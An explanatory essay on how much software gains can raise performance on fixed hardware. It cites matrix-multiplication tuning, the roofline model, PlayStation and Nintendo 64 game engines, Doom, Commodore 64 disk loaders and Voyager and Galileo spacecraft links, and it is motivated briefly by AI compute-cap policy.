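# How much capability software can add to fixed hardware over a decade

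## What does it mean to get more out of the same machine?

A computer's performance depends on its hardware and the programs it runs. The hardware stays the same unless someone replaces a part, but the programs can keep improving as long as people rewrite them. A ten-year-old machine running new software may therefore do much more than it did when it was new.

In the early decades of computing, programmers had to seek such gains. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on software performance, recalls that they had to plan programs around the machine, and that many programs would not fit without intense tuning. Faster hardware later made much of this work unnecessary. An Apple II of 1977 cost $1,395 and ran at 1 MHz with 48 kilobytes of memory; a Power Macintosh G5 of 2004 cost $1,499 and ran at 1.8 GHz with 256 megabytes. Because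 hardware improved this much at a roughly constant price, inefficiency built up in ordinary software. Clock speeds stopped climbing at about the time of the G5, and Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, argue that the most promising sources of further performance are now software, algorithms and chip architecture, since transistors cannot get much smaller.

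The question also matters for AI policy, because many safety proposals work by limiting chips. One example is a compute cap, a legal or treaty limit on how many chips anyone may hold or how much computing a training run may use. Such proposals rest on the assumption, often unstated, that a given stock of chips yields a bounded amount of capability. If better software keeps getting more from the same chips, that bound rises, and a cap that was tight in one year may be loose some years later. A related worry is hardware overhang, in which existing hardware could support far more capability than current software gets from it. Whether either concern is serious depends on how much capability software can add, and comparing that across consoles, solvers and AI models requires a common set of measures.

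### Speedup, headroom and realised share

A fixed platform is a machine whose processor, memory and other parts do not change while its software does. The simplest measure of progress on such a platform is the speedup *S*, the old running time divided by the new running time for the same task on the same machine:

*S* = *T*(old) / *T*(new)

Since records cover different spans of time, comparing them requires a yearly rate. The annual factor *a* is the constant yearly multiplier that would give the observed speedup over *t* years:

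*a* = *S*^(1/*t*)

Over ten years, a thousandfold speedup gives an annual factor of about 2.0, and a tenfold speedup gives about 1.26. The factor is an average, so one rewrite in the third year gives the same figure as a decade of steady work if the total speedup is the same.

Headroom is the gap between what a platform does with its present software and the most any software could make it do. As a ratio it is the present running time divided by the running time of the best possible program. The realised share *r* is the part of the headroom already used, counted from some starting program and measured on a logarithmic scale:

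*r* = ln(speedup achieved) / ln(speedup possible)

The realised share is calculated with logarithms because speedups multiply. Suppose a program could become 1,000 times faster and has so far become 10 times faster. Reaching the limit takes three tenfold improvements, and programmers have made one of them, so the realised share is one third. On an ordinary scale it would be 1%, which would make the progress look negligible.

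### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from higher utilisation, the share of a machine's peak speed that a program uses. Low utilisation is common because programmers build software in layers, adapting general-purpose code to a narrower job instead of writing new code. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, the computer science laboratory's account of the 2020 paper, shows how the losses compound. If each layer is 80% as efficient as a custom solution, twenty layers leave the code roughly 100 times less efficient than it could be (0.8²⁰ is about 0.012).

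Other gains are algorithmic, meaning the program needs fewer operations for the same result. Finding one record in an unsorted table of a million entries requires checking the entries one by one. An index, which is a separate sorted guide to the table, reduces the search to a handful of steps. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes adding an index as probably the most common algorithmic improvement in software engineering, and one that often makes programs thousands of times faster. The speedup depends on the table's size, so no single number describes it. An efficiency gain that grows with the amount of computing used is called scale-dependent, and a test on small problems will understate it.

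An algorithmic gain can reduce utilisation, because an algorithm with fewer operations may jump around in memory and leave the processor idle. Chellappa, Franchetti and Püschel, in *How To Write Fast Numerical Code*, warn that straightforward implementations of the algorithms with the lowest operation count often fall short of the best possible speed by a factor of ten or more. The number of operations saved is therefore a poor guide to the time saved, which has to be measured by running the program.

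Some apparent software progress comes from resources outside the platform, such as an added chip, a larger memory or a neural network trained on bigger machines. The network is the easiest to overlook because the owner of an old desktop computer can install a small one as a file, without adding any parts. Producing the numbers in that file, however, may have taken months of computing on hardware that the desktop could never match. The gain should count when measuring what the old desktop can do today, but including it would be misleading when asking what would have happened if every machine in the world had stayed the same, because nobody could then have trained the network.

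### One multiplication, ten programs

The multiplication of two large matrices (square tables of numbers) shows how much low utilisation can hide. It is the standard example of Leiserson and his co-authors, and the 2018 lecture goes through it in the most detail. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. To find one entry of the result, the program takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The whole job takes 2 × 4,096³ = 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, floating-point operations. (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.)

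The machine is a rented server with two processor chips of nine cores each. At 2.9 billion cycles per second and 16 operations per core per cycle, its peak speed is about 836 billion FLOP per second. Leiserson ran these versions on it:

| Version | Time (seconds) | Speedup over Python | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,042 | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 18 | 0.014% |
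| Loops in a better order | 178 | 118 | 0.093% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 385 | 0.30% |
| All 18 cores in use | 3.04 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Work divided into tiles | 1.79 | 11,772 | 9.2% |
| Recursive division into blocks | 1.30 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

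Python is slow here because an interpreter reads, decodes and carries out each statement every time it runs, while a compiler translates a C program into machine code once, beforehand. Swapping two lines, which reorders the loops, speeds the program up by a further factor of 6.5. In the original order, the innermost loop reads down a column of the second matrix, where neighbouring entries are 4,096 positions apart in memory. The processor fetches memory in 64-byte blocks, each big enough for eight numbers, but the loop uses only one number from each block. After the swap, the innermost loop reads along rows and uses all eight. The share of requests that miss the cache, the small, fast memory beside the processor, falls from 7.7% to 1.0%.

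Up to this point, 17 of the 18 cores have been idle. Splitting the outermost loop across all of them makes the program almost exactly 18 times faster, though splitting the innermost loop instead makes it about ten times slower than on one core. Tiling and recursion then cut the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache while the program reuses them, which reduces misses in the largest cache from 8.6 billion to 64 million. The first recursive version divided the blocks too finely and took 94 seconds, some fifty times longer than the tiled program it was meant to beat, and Leiserson fixed it by keeping the blocks larger. The final steps use the processor's vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. The finished program is slightly faster than Intel's own professionally written library, which took 0.41 seconds.

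All ten programs perform the same 137 billion arithmetic operations, so every step in the table is a gain in utilisation rather than an algorithmic one. This includes the move from Python to C, even though the processor then executes far fewer instructions, because the instructions removed were interpreter overhead.

Leiserson tells students not to expect a speedup of 53,292 elsewhere. Matrix multiplication is unusually regular and splits easily across cores. The total also depends heavily on the starting point. Hardly anyone would choose plain Python loops for this job, and measured from the C program that already uses all 18 cores, the remaining steps give a speedup of only 7.8. The speedup also depends on the machine. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) reports a speedup of about 3,000 on a laptop, from 512.6 seconds in plain Python to 0.171 seconds with a tuned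 numerical library. Very low starting utilisation does recur, however. In *The Scalability-Efficiency/Maintainability-Portability Trade-off in Simulation Software Engineering* (2016), a simple four-line program for matrices of the same size ran at 0.22 billion FLOP per second, the theoretical peak of a Pentium chip from 1996, and tuning brought it to almost half of the machine's peak. The tuned code was more specialised and harder to maintain or move to another machine, which is one reason why so much capacity goes unused in practice.

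### A known ceiling and an unknown one

At the machine's full peak speed, the matrix program's 137 billion operations would take 0.164 seconds. The optimised program took 0.39 seconds, so it could still run about 2.4 times faster. That puts the possible speedup over plain Python at about 128,000 times. The speedup achieved was 53,292 times, which on a logarithmic scale is ln(53,292) / ln(128,000), or 93%, of what is possible.

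Peak arithmetic speed is not always the limit that binds. A processor can only work on numbers that have reached it, and memory delivers them at a limited rate, the memory bandwidth. The roofline model of Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, combines the two limits in one formula:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. If the memory of the server above delivers, as a round figure, 100 billion bytes per second, a program needs at least 8.4 FLOP per byte before peak speed becomes the limit. Adding two long lists of numbers takes only 1/24 of a FLOP per byte, because each addition reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one. Its attainable speed is therefore about 4 billion FLOP per second. At that speed the program has no headroom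 left, even though it runs at half of one per cent of peak and its utilisation alone would imply a possible speedup of 200.

Matrix multiplication is at the other extreme, because each number is used in thousands of operations. If the program moved every entry only once, its intensity would be 341 FLOP per byte. The untuned loops have a lower intensity because they fetch the same numbers repeatedly. Computing one row of the result, which has 4,096 entries, takes about 16.8 million memory accesses, while computing a 64-by-64 block, which has the same number of entries, takes about 528,000. Working in such blocks, known as tiling, therefore raises the intensity without changing the arithmetic.

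Engineers can work out the ceiling on utilisation for a given list of operations from the peak speed and bandwidth on a specification sheet, but the sheet doesn't give the fewest operations a task needs. The ordinary method of multiplying matrices treats each matrix as four blocks and performs eight block multiplications. People had used it for more than a century, and nothing about it suggested that it was wasteful, but in 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough. Applying his method at every level of division cuts the number of multiplications in the 4,096-size problem by a factor of (8/7)¹², or about five, though it requires extra additions and uses memory in a less orderly way. For matrices of size 64 the factor is only 2.2, so this gain also depends on scale.

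Mathematicians have since found methods that need even fewer operations, at least for enormous matrices. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) describes how they translate the problem into one about tensors, three-dimensional arrays of numbers, for which faster procedures already exist, and then work out how large a matrix multiplication can be done with the same effort. Each such method proves an upper limit on the minimum number of operations. Proving that no better method exists is usually much harder, and for most problems the proven lower limit is far below the number of operations the best known method uses.

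The realised share of the matrix program can therefore only be bounded. Any algorithm must read both matrices and write the result, which means moving about 400 million bytes and takes 0.004 seconds at 100 billion bytes per second. The best possible time is therefore between 0.004 and roughly 0.164 seconds, the remaining headroom is between about 2.4 and 97, and the realised share is between 70% and 93%. This is a favourable case because the task is precisely defined and the argument for the lower limit is simple. No comparable argument exists for choosing a good chess move or answering a question in English, since nobody knows how little computing would suffice. Past speedups on such tasks give a minimum for the headroom that originally existed, but they can't be used to work out how much is left.

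### Time, tasks solved and ratings

Some fields measure what a machine can do by running time, some by how many tasks from a fixed set a program solves within a time limit, and others by a program's results against opponents. The same progress can look quite different on these scales.

Suppose a program doubles in speed every year for four years on fixed hardware. A task that took 16 hours now takes one, a speedup of 16. Suppose the program also has 100 problems to solve, with an hour for each, and every doubling of speed lets it solve ten more. If it solved 40 at the start, it solves 80 at the end, so its score only doubles. If the program instead plays a game, and each doubling of speed adds 60 points on the Elo scale used in chess, the new version leads the old one by 240 points. A lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so the new version should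 take about 80% of the points in a match between them. It is clearly better, but that result hardly suggests a factor of 16.

The count of solved tasks can also exaggerate how fast the software is improving. If all 100 problems had needed between 17 and 20 hours at the start, the program would have solved none of them in the four years. One more doubling would have brought them all under an hour, and the score would have gone from 0 to 100 in a single year, even though the software was improving at the same pace as before.

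## How much more did programmers get out of game consoles over time?

Game consoles are nearly fixed platforms. A manufacturer sells the same processor and memory for years so that every game runs on every unit, and a studio that wants its next game to do more has to improve the software. Appearance is a poor measure of that improvement. Players often say that a console's last games look far better than its first, but budgets and artists change too. Few people have measured what the programs were doing inside the machine.

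### PlayStation 2 games three years after launch

The best record comes from Sony's European support team. The team used a special version of the PlayStation 2, the Performance Analyser, to record more than 100 internal signals, cycle by cycle, over several frames of a running game. (A frame is one complete picture, and the console draws up to 60 a second.) *Reaching for the Limits of PS2 Performance* (Lemarié, 2003) summarises two years of these scans. The console went on sale in Japan in March 2000, so studios had known it for about three years when the paper appeared.

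The PlayStation 2's main chip contains an ordinary processor and two vector units, small processors that do arithmetic on four numbers at once. Games need them because the graphics chip only fills in pixels, so another part of the machine must first work out where each polygon (one of the flat shapes, mostly triangles, that make up a 3D scene) falls on the screen. Copetti explains that one unit, VU1, suits this job because it sits beside the interface to the graphics chip and runs its own programs. The other, VU0, has a quarter of VU1's memory and sits beside the main processor, which it assists. VU0 can run its own program or take instructions from the main processor one at a time, which is easier for the programmer but leaves part of the unit unused.

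On average, the games kept VU1 busy 56% of the time and VU0 only 2%. Most games did not use VU0 at all, and even the best performers reached only 8%. Lemarié thought VU1 should run almost all the time, but found that it often waited for a texture (the image that covers a polygon) or for the graphics chip to finish a large polygon. If the two units are counted as equally fast, the games used about 29% of the vector capacity, so full use would have provided about 3.4 times as much computation. No real game would get that far, and Lemarié warned that higher VU1 figures did not always mean better performance, as a busy unit may be doing little useful work.

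The ordinary processor slowed games the most. Its cache holds 16 kilobytes of instructions and 8 kilobytes of data, and games often needed instructions or data that weren't in it. Some fixes were easy. Compilers offered a choice between "fast code" and "small code" and usually defaulted to fast code, but small code fits the cache better, and choosing it saved up to 10% with one mouse click. Sony's team also kept finding double-precision numbers in programs whose developers were sure they had none. The console can handle these numbers only through slow software routines.

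The scanned games drew 52,000 polygons per frame on average, with a range of 10,000 to 145,000. The fastest seemed to be one that drew 125,000 at 60 frames a second, or 7.5 million a second, while most games drew between 2 and 5 million. The leading studio was therefore getting 1.5 to 4 times as much geometry out of the machine as a typical competitor at about the same time. In 1999 Microprocessor Report, a trade journal, had given the chip's peak output as 75 million polygons a second, ten times or more what the best game drew, but that figure covers the arithmetic alone. A game also has to light and texture its polygons and run everything else in its world, so the gap is a poor guide to how much faster the games could have been.

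Studios kept writing for the PlayStation 2 for years after these scans, and Lemarié had already noticed more use of VU0 in recent games. The scans cannot show what programmers had achieved by 2010, and there is little evidence on later games. In *Questions about PS2*, a thread on the Beyond3D forum, one participant ran several games on a PC program that imitates the console, and switched its imitation of VU0 from a fast method to a slow one. The more a game relies on VU0, the more this should slow it down. *Ratchet & Clank 3*, from 2004, took an extra 147 milliseconds per frame. Four other games took an extra 7 to 11 milliseconds, and *Gran Turismo 4* hardly slowed. Another participant reckoned that the four were using VU0 at 5–10% if *Ratchet & Clank 3* was typical of games that use it heavily, but added that *Ratchet & Clank 3* might be an unusually bad case for the slow method. According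 to the thread, Sony's analyser may also have missed work that the main processor passes to VU0 one instruction at a time, so the true use of VU0 in 2003 may have been well above 2%.

### Spreading work across the PlayStation 3

The PlayStation 3, released in 2006, posed a harder version of the same problem. Its Cell chip had one ordinary core and six side processors that games could use. Each side processor had 256 kilobytes of memory and no cache, so programmers had to write code to move every piece of data in and out. Early games left much of the chip's capacity idle. Just before the release of *Uncharted* in 2007, Evan Wells, co-president of Naughty Dog, said in GameSpot's *Q&A* that profiling showed the game using a third to a half of the Cell.

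Two years later the studio released *Uncharted 2*, after rewriting almost its entire graphics engine. In Gamasutra's *Naughty Dog* (2009), lead designer Neil Druckmann said that the side processors had been idle about 70% of the time in the first game and were never idle in the second. The two accounts are consistent, because one fully busy core and six side processors at 30% come to 40% of the chip. The rise from 30% to 100% is a 3.3-fold increase in busy time, which the studio used for better shadows and depth of field (the blurring of anything the camera isn't focused on), among other things. This is an upper estimate of the speedup, because a processor can be busy running inefficient code. Druckmann said that there was still room to optimise.

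Timings from the shooter *Killzone 2* help show how much of such an increase is a real speedup. *The PlayStation®3's SPUs in the Real World* (Van der Leeuw, 2009), a talk by the technical director of the studio Guerrilla Games, gives times for individual parts of the game. Updating the particles that make up smoke, sparks and explosions used to take about 20 of the 33 milliseconds available for each frame on the main core. After the rewrite, it took less than 1 millisecond there and about 15 on the side processors. The main core's share of the work was therefore done more than 20 times faster, but total processor time fell only from about 20 milliseconds to about 16, a speedup of 1.25. Nearly all of the benefit came from moving the work to processors that would otherwise have been idle.

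The rewrite took about ten months. The old code followed pointers all over memory, and the side processors could not work that way, so the programmers packed the data into continuous blocks. The new code also ran faster on ordinary Intel processors. Van der Leeuw said the team had never known how much time the old system spent waiting for memory.

Another change in the same game was worth making even though it used more computing in total. Blur and glow effects had taken 20% of the graphics chip's time. The team moved part of this work to the side processors, which cut that figure to 14% but took 12% of the time of five side processors. The side processors were slower at the job, but the graphics chip was limiting the game's speed. The effects also looked better, because depth of field could now use 36 samples per point instead of 8. A game runs only as fast as its most overloaded part, so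 a small saving there may raise the frame rate more than a large saving elsewhere.

### What hobbyists found decades later

Commercial work on a console stops when its games no longer sell, which may be long before programmers have reached the limits of the hardware. Hobbyists have since gone back to some old machines and measured how much capability was still unused.

Nintendo released *Super Mario 64* with the Nintendo 64 in 1996. Kaze Emanuar, who builds new games out of it, told Software Engineering Daily (2024) that one spot in a level he was making ran at about nine frames a second on the real console. After he rewrote nearly all of the engine, the same spot ran at about 60. That is a speedup of about 6.7 times, and possibly more, since the console cannot display more than 60 frames a second. NME's *‘Super Mario 64’ modder spends weeks fixing the game’s source code* gives a similar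 figure for his revised code, "up to six times faster".

Both numbers are maximums. The slow spot was in Emanuar's own level, which Nintendo's engine had never had to draw, and he started work on it because it ran so badly. Set Side B's *Retro Game Coders* noted that his engine had reached 60 frames a second, but not yet in a playable version of the original game. The original was also a weak baseline, since Emanuar could still switch on compiler optimisation, which alone tripled the speed of the matrix program in the previous section. According to Set Side B's *Mario 64's Optimization Paradox*, he traces the slowness to cache misses rather than to the number of triangles, which matches what Sony found on the PlayStation 2. Cache misses are especially harmful on the Nintendo 64 because the processor and the graphics chip share one memory, so every fetch by the processor also delays the drawing.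 Emanuar therefore arranged the code so that a whole task fits in the cache.

Emanuar could do this only because other hobbyists had recovered the source code. They identified the compiler Nintendo had used, then wrote C functions until each one compiled to the same bytes as the original. Before that, he had edited the game's machine instructions line by line.

Much less remained in the code that Nintendo had tuned with care. The Nintendo 64's graphics chip runs a small program, its microcode, which turns a game's list of shapes into triangles ready for drawing. Nintendo improved it while the console was on sale: Nintendo's *Graphics Microcode* (1999) describes one series, F3DEX, as a tuned version of its predecessor. HackerN64, a hobbyist project, has since rewritten the later F3DEX2 as F3DEX3 and counted by hand the cycles that each needs. The counts below are for the faster of the two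 F3DEX3 versions:

| Operation | Nintendo's F3DEX2 (cycles) | Hobbyists' F3DEX3 (cycles) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a triangle | 172 | 149 | 1.15 |
| Two corner points, no lighting | 54 | 54 | 1.00 |
| Two corner points, one nearby lamp | 276 | 194 | 1.42 |
| Two corner points, seven nearby lamps | 1,140 | 656 | 1.74 |

The rewrite gained little or nothing in processing unlit points and drawing triangles, which games do all the time. The larger gains are in lighting from nearby lamps, which Nintendo probably had less reason to tune. Speeding up one part of the chip could also slow a game down. HackerN64's *Removed Features* recounts that early versions of F3DEX3 relieved the part that draws pixels by giving more work to the part that runs the microcode. This suited the adventure game *Ocarina of Time*, where drawing was nearly always the bottleneck. In Emanuar's game the two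 parts were already roughly in balance, and the new microcode slowed the game down. He adopted F3DEX3 only when a later version was slightly faster on both parts.

The cleanest measurement of a whole game comes from a PC rather than a console. In *Why fastDOOM is fast* (2025), Sanglard compared the 1993 shooter *Doom* with FastDoom, a modern reworking by Victor Nieto, on one unchanged IBM computer with a 486 processor. Both programs replayed the same recorded session. The frame rate rose from 21.5 to 30.1 a second, a speedup of 1.40, and on a more demanding level of *Doom II* from 16.8 to 24.9, or 1.48. A later test, Sanglard's *Building a Quake PC* (2026), gave similar ratios on three processors:

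| Processor | *Doom* (frames per second) | FastDoom (frames per second) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 22 | 32 | 1.45 |
| 486, 100 MHz | 29 | 39 | 1.34 |
| Pentium MMX, 233 MHz | 81 | 120 | 1.48 |

The original *Doom* ran 3.7 times faster on the fastest of these processors than on the slowest, a far larger gain than came from improving the software with three decades of hindsight.

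To find out where the gain came from, Sanglard ran all 52 releases of FastDoom. He then built a separate program from each of its 3,042 recorded changes and timed those in the five releases that had gained the most. A modern compiler on its own made only a marginal difference. The best change in the first release added two frames a second by redrawing the status bar's percentages only when they changed. Most of the remaining gain came from small savings, and nearly half of the changes in that release deleted code. Nieto also removed joystick support and network play, so FastDoom does slightly less than the original.

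A factor of about 1.4 is small because *Doom*'s programmers had already worked hard on its speed before release. For instance, they wrote directly to separate banks of video memory, and John Carmack, the lead programmer, put the gain at 10–15% on most video cards. The same studio's *Quake* (1996) loses almost half its speed without its hand-written assembly code, according to a note by Carmack quoted in *How Michael Abrash doubled Quake framerate* (Sanglard, 2026). A comparison that starts from the released game leaves out that gain of nearly a factor of two.

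### A slow disk drive and an impossible film

Enthusiasts cite much larger factors for the home computers of the early 1980s. The best example is the Commodore 64's disk drive, which loads about 400 bytes a second with its standard software, so a program that fills the machine's memory takes more than two minutes to load. In 1985, Lewis's magazine article *TurboDisk* provided a replacement routine that made loading at least three times faster. In 2021 Lagendijk reported the release of Transwarp, which loads up to 50 times faster from a standard drive.

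These gains used parts that every owner already had. The drive contains its own processor and 2 kilobytes of memory, and, as Akesson explains, Commodore left a way for the computer to send it new code. But the drive's original slowness was the result of a mistake. *Why was the Commodore 64 Disk Drive So Slow?* (Nazar, 2024) traces the mistake to the VIC-20, an earlier Commodore computer. Its engineers had planned to send data through a chip that handles eight bits without involving the processor, at 10,000 bytes a second or more. Shortly before release they found a bug in the chip, and made the processor check for each bit instead. The Commodore 64 had a corrected chip, but a late change to its circuit board removed the wire that the fast mode needed.

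The planned speed is about 25 times the measured 403 bytes a second. Of Transwarp's 50-fold speedup, a factor of about 25 therefore makes up for a fault in the design, and the remaining factor of about 2 is a gain over the planned speed. Transwarp also needs its files in a special format, so it cannot speed up an old disk until the files are converted.

In 2014 Jim Leonard, who writes as Trixter, showed a film in graphics mode on the first IBM PC, a 1981 model, after declaring this impossible in a 2007 talk. He had shown a film with sound on the same model in 2004, using text characters as crude pixels because text mode needs only 2 kilobytes of screen memory. Graphics mode needs 16 kilobytes, which at 24 frames a second comes to 384 kilobytes of data a second. Leonard had ruled it out because the PC could change its screen memory at only 240 kilobytes a second and hard drives of the period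 delivered about 90.

Trixter (2014) explains how in *8088 Domination Post-Mortem, Part 1*. Successive frames of a film are often nearly alike, so the program changes only the parts that differ. Beforehand, a separate program, the encoder, lists the differences between frames, sorts them with the largest areas first, and adds up the processor time and disk reading each will need. When a frame reaches its limit, the encoder either carries the remaining changes over to the next frame or drops them. These are the smallest changes, so viewers hardly notice. The bandwidth limits that Leonard calculated in 2007 were correct and still hold, but he wrongly assumed that every byte had to change.

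Graphics mode has eight times as much screen memory as the text mode of the first film, but the speedup is less than eightfold because most of that memory doesn't change between frames. The film also needs hardware that the original PC did not have. Trixter's *8088 Domination* (2014) lists a Sound Blaster card and a hard drive among the requirements, and the encoder needs a far more powerful computer. Compressing even the simpler 2004 film took several seconds per frame on a PC some twenty years newer than the one that played it, according to Leonard's comment on multimedia.cx's *8088 Corruption Data Format*. With 3,389 frames, that is hours of work for less than two minutes of film.

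### What survives the objections

Console games also sometimes relied on hardware outside the console, especially on machines that took cartridges. The cartridge of *Star Fox* (1993), for the Super Nintendo, contained an extra processor, the Super FX, with about three times the clock speed of the console's own. The Nintendo 64 accepted a module that doubled its 4 megabytes of memory, and its cartridges grew from 8 megabytes for *Super Mario 64* to as much as 64 megabytes for later games. The improvement in these consoles' best-looking games over the years therefore came partly from extra hardware that players bought with the games.

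PlayStation 2 and 3 games came on discs, which cannot carry a processor but can carry the results of computing done elsewhere. For each level of *Killzone 2*, the studio calculated about 2,500 light probes in advance, each describing the light at a particular point. It also prepared maps that the computer-controlled soldiers used to judge where they could see and shoot. A studio with faster workstations can put more of these results on the disc, which makes the game look better and its soldiers seem cleverer, even though the console is no more efficient.

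Money has a similar effect. *Killzone 2* had an average team of about 120 people, of whom at most 27 were programmers, and Naughty Dog needed 30–40% more staff than on the PlayStation 2 to work nearly as fast. Many of the extra hours went into models, textures and animation, which improve a game's appearance without making its code faster. Better programming tools do improve the software, although a studio that benefits from them may have done little of the work. Guerrilla replaced animation code that had taken about 20% of the main core's time with Sony's animation library, which took less than 12% of one side processor's time, and any other PlayStation 3 studio could do the same.

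Frame rates can hide progress or exaggerate it. Whenever Guerrilla's programmers made the particle system faster, the artists used more particles, and the programmers had to speed it up again. A player would have seen thicker smoke at the same 30 frames a second. The polygon counts per frame in Sony's scans can also mislead, because 60% of the games ran at 30 frames a second or less (25 in Europe) and so had at least twice as long to draw each frame. If the game with 145,000 polygons per frame was one of them, it drew at most 4.4 million a second, while the game with 125,000 drew 7.5 million. Frame rates can exaggerate progress when a console waits for the screen to refresh, because a small improvement can then raise the rate from 30 to 60 frames a second. In Sony's scans, processing time averaged 120%, presumably of the interval between two refreshes. A game at 120% needs a speedup of only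 1.2 to double its frame rate.

Selection bias inflates the estimates, because studios give conference talks about their successes and hobbyists publish the scenes that improved the most. *Uncharted 2* was among the best-looking games of its generation, so its full use of the side processors isn't typical of what an ordinary studio managed in 2009. Sony's averages are less biased because they include mediocre games, but they cover one short period and don't follow any studio from its first game to its last.

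The most reliable records compare the same scene on the same machine before and after the software changed. For whole games that had good programmers from the start, they show speedups of 1.3 to 1.5. The only much larger result for a game is Emanuar's 6.7, measured at the slowest spot in a level that the original engine was never built for. The commercial records fall in between, with ceilings of 3.4 for the PlayStation 2's vector units and 3.3 for the PlayStation 3's side processors. If a studio reached such a ceiling during a console's commercial life and hobbyists later found another factor of 1.45, the total would be nearly 5, though no single machine has both measurements. A defensible range for a whole game over a console's lifetime is therefore about 1.5 to 7. Over ten years, that is a factor of 1.04 to 1.21 per year, though the upper end depends on one programmer's account of his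 slowest scene.

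## What has new software done for computers that could not be replaced?

Unlike the owner of an old console, who can buy a new one, engineers cannot fit a faster processor to a spacecraft on its way to Neptune. They can only send it new programs by radio or improve the receiving equipment on Earth. Makers of cheap chips and cars have a similar but milder problem once millions of customers own the hardware.

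### Sending pictures from the outer planets

Distance limits how fast a spacecraft can send data, because its signal weakens with the square of the distance and a weaker signal carries fewer bits per second. Voyager 2, launched in 1977, sent up to 115,200 bits a second from Jupiter. NASA's *Voyager Telecommunication* compares the later rates with what the ground stations of 1979–1981 could have received:

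| Planet | Expected rate with old stations (bits per second) | Achieved rate (bits per second) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn (1981) | about 29,000 | 44,800 | 1.5 |
| Uranus (1986) | about 9,000 | 29,900 | 3.3 |
| Neptune (1989) | about 3,200 | 21,600 | 6.8 |

NASA attributes these factors to changes on the ground. It widened its largest dishes from 64 to 70 metres and combined signals from several antennas, including the 27 dishes of a radio observatory in New Mexico.

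After the Saturn encounter, engineers also wrote onboard software to compress Voyager's images. Each image has 800 lines of 800 pixels, with 8 bits for the brightness of each pixel, or 5.12 million bits in all. Neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same brightness, so the program sent only the differences between them. This cut the data in a typical image by 60%, so the same link could deliver 2.5 times as many images. *Voyager Image Data Compression and Block Encoding* (Urban, 1987) describes the method as fully reversible, so compression did not reduce image quality.

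The compression program ran on Voyager's backup data computer. The gain came from using idle hardware, as it did with the PlayStation 3's side processors, but Voyager's computer had been idle because it was a spare.

Voyager also changed its error-correcting code, which adds extra bits so that a receiver can repair damaged data. The old code added one extra bit for every bit of data, and the new one added about one for every five. This cut the number of transmitted bits per bit of data from 2 to about 1.2, a further factor of 1.67. The new code, which used an experimental encoder that Voyager had carried since launch, also cut the error rate from five bits in a thousand to one in a million. Compressed images need this protection because one wrong difference shifts every value calculated from it.

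For images, the two on-board changes together give a factor of about 4.2. Urban more cautiously estimates that the rate needed for telemetry as a whole fell by over 50%, a factor of at least 2. Over the nine years from launch to Uranus, these factors work out to between 1.08 and 1.17 per year, similar to the figures for console games.

### Rescuing Galileo

The Jupiter probe Galileo needed new software because its main antenna, a 4.6-metre dish folded for launch, failed to open properly in April 1991. *Optimizing the Galileo Space Communication Link* (Statman, 1994) describes how engineers redesigned the link around a small antenna that spreads its signal widely instead of focusing it on Earth. The planned maximum rate had been 134,400 bits a second. According to NASA, the small antenna could at first send only 8 to 16 bits a second from Jupiter, and the redesign raised this to as much as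 160.

Compression had to run on processors designed in the late 1970s, with less than 1 megabyte of memory between them. The team chose a method that needs only whole-number arithmetic, which suits such processors. It describes each part of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and discards fine detail that contributes little. This could shrink images by up to a factor of ten, but they lost some quality, so that factor overstates the speedup. Earlier missions had rejected methods that lose quality because their data were unique. Galileo's scientists judged the results acceptable but not ideal.

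Galileo's new error-correcting code shows how hard it can be to separate the spacecraft's contribution from the ground's. Engineers could not bypass the hardware encoder, so they placed a software encoder in front of it, and together the two produced a stronger code. With the other coding changes, the gain was about 1.8 decibels. Decibels measure signal power on a logarithmic scale, so this is a factor of 10^(1.8/10), or about 1.5.

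Encoding in this way takes little computing, but decoding takes a great deal. The usual decoder keeps track of 2^(*K*−1) possible states of the encoder, where *K* is the number of successive data bits that influence each transmitted bit. Raising *K* from 7 to 14 multiplied the number of states by 128, from 64 to 8,192. The spacecraft's new program would have been useless without computers on Earth to decode its data. After the first decoding, these computers decoded the data again, using the bits they had already corrected to help with the rest.

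One change made entirely on the ground was a quieter receiver at the 70-metre antenna in Canberra, which gave a gain of 0.97 decibels, or a factor of 1.25. The receiver and the coding together explain less than a doubling of the raw data rate, which rose at least tenfold. *The Galileo Spacecraft*, a later NASA summary, lists the other changes, including combining antennas on different continents, more sensitive receivers, more efficient modulation and variable data rates. Ground stations probably contributed more to the rise in raw rate than the on-board computers did. The spacecraft also compressed its data, which added a gain beyond the rise in raw rate.

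Galileo's tape recorder held about 100 megabytes, which the planned link could have sent in an hour and forty minutes. At 160 bits a second, the same data would take 58 days without compression. The team therefore had the spacecraft fill the tape during its brief encounters with Jupiter's moons and send the contents during the long cruises between them. Ground stations had to receive its signal around the clock for almost two years as a result.

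### A rover that thinks while it drives

NASA's Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012, shows what a better schedule can do without help from the ground. Its wheels slip on sand and rock, and it can measure the slip only by comparing pictures taken before and after a move. For years it drove one metre, stopped to take and analyse a pair of pictures, and then drove the next metre. This left its processor mostly idle while the wheels turned.

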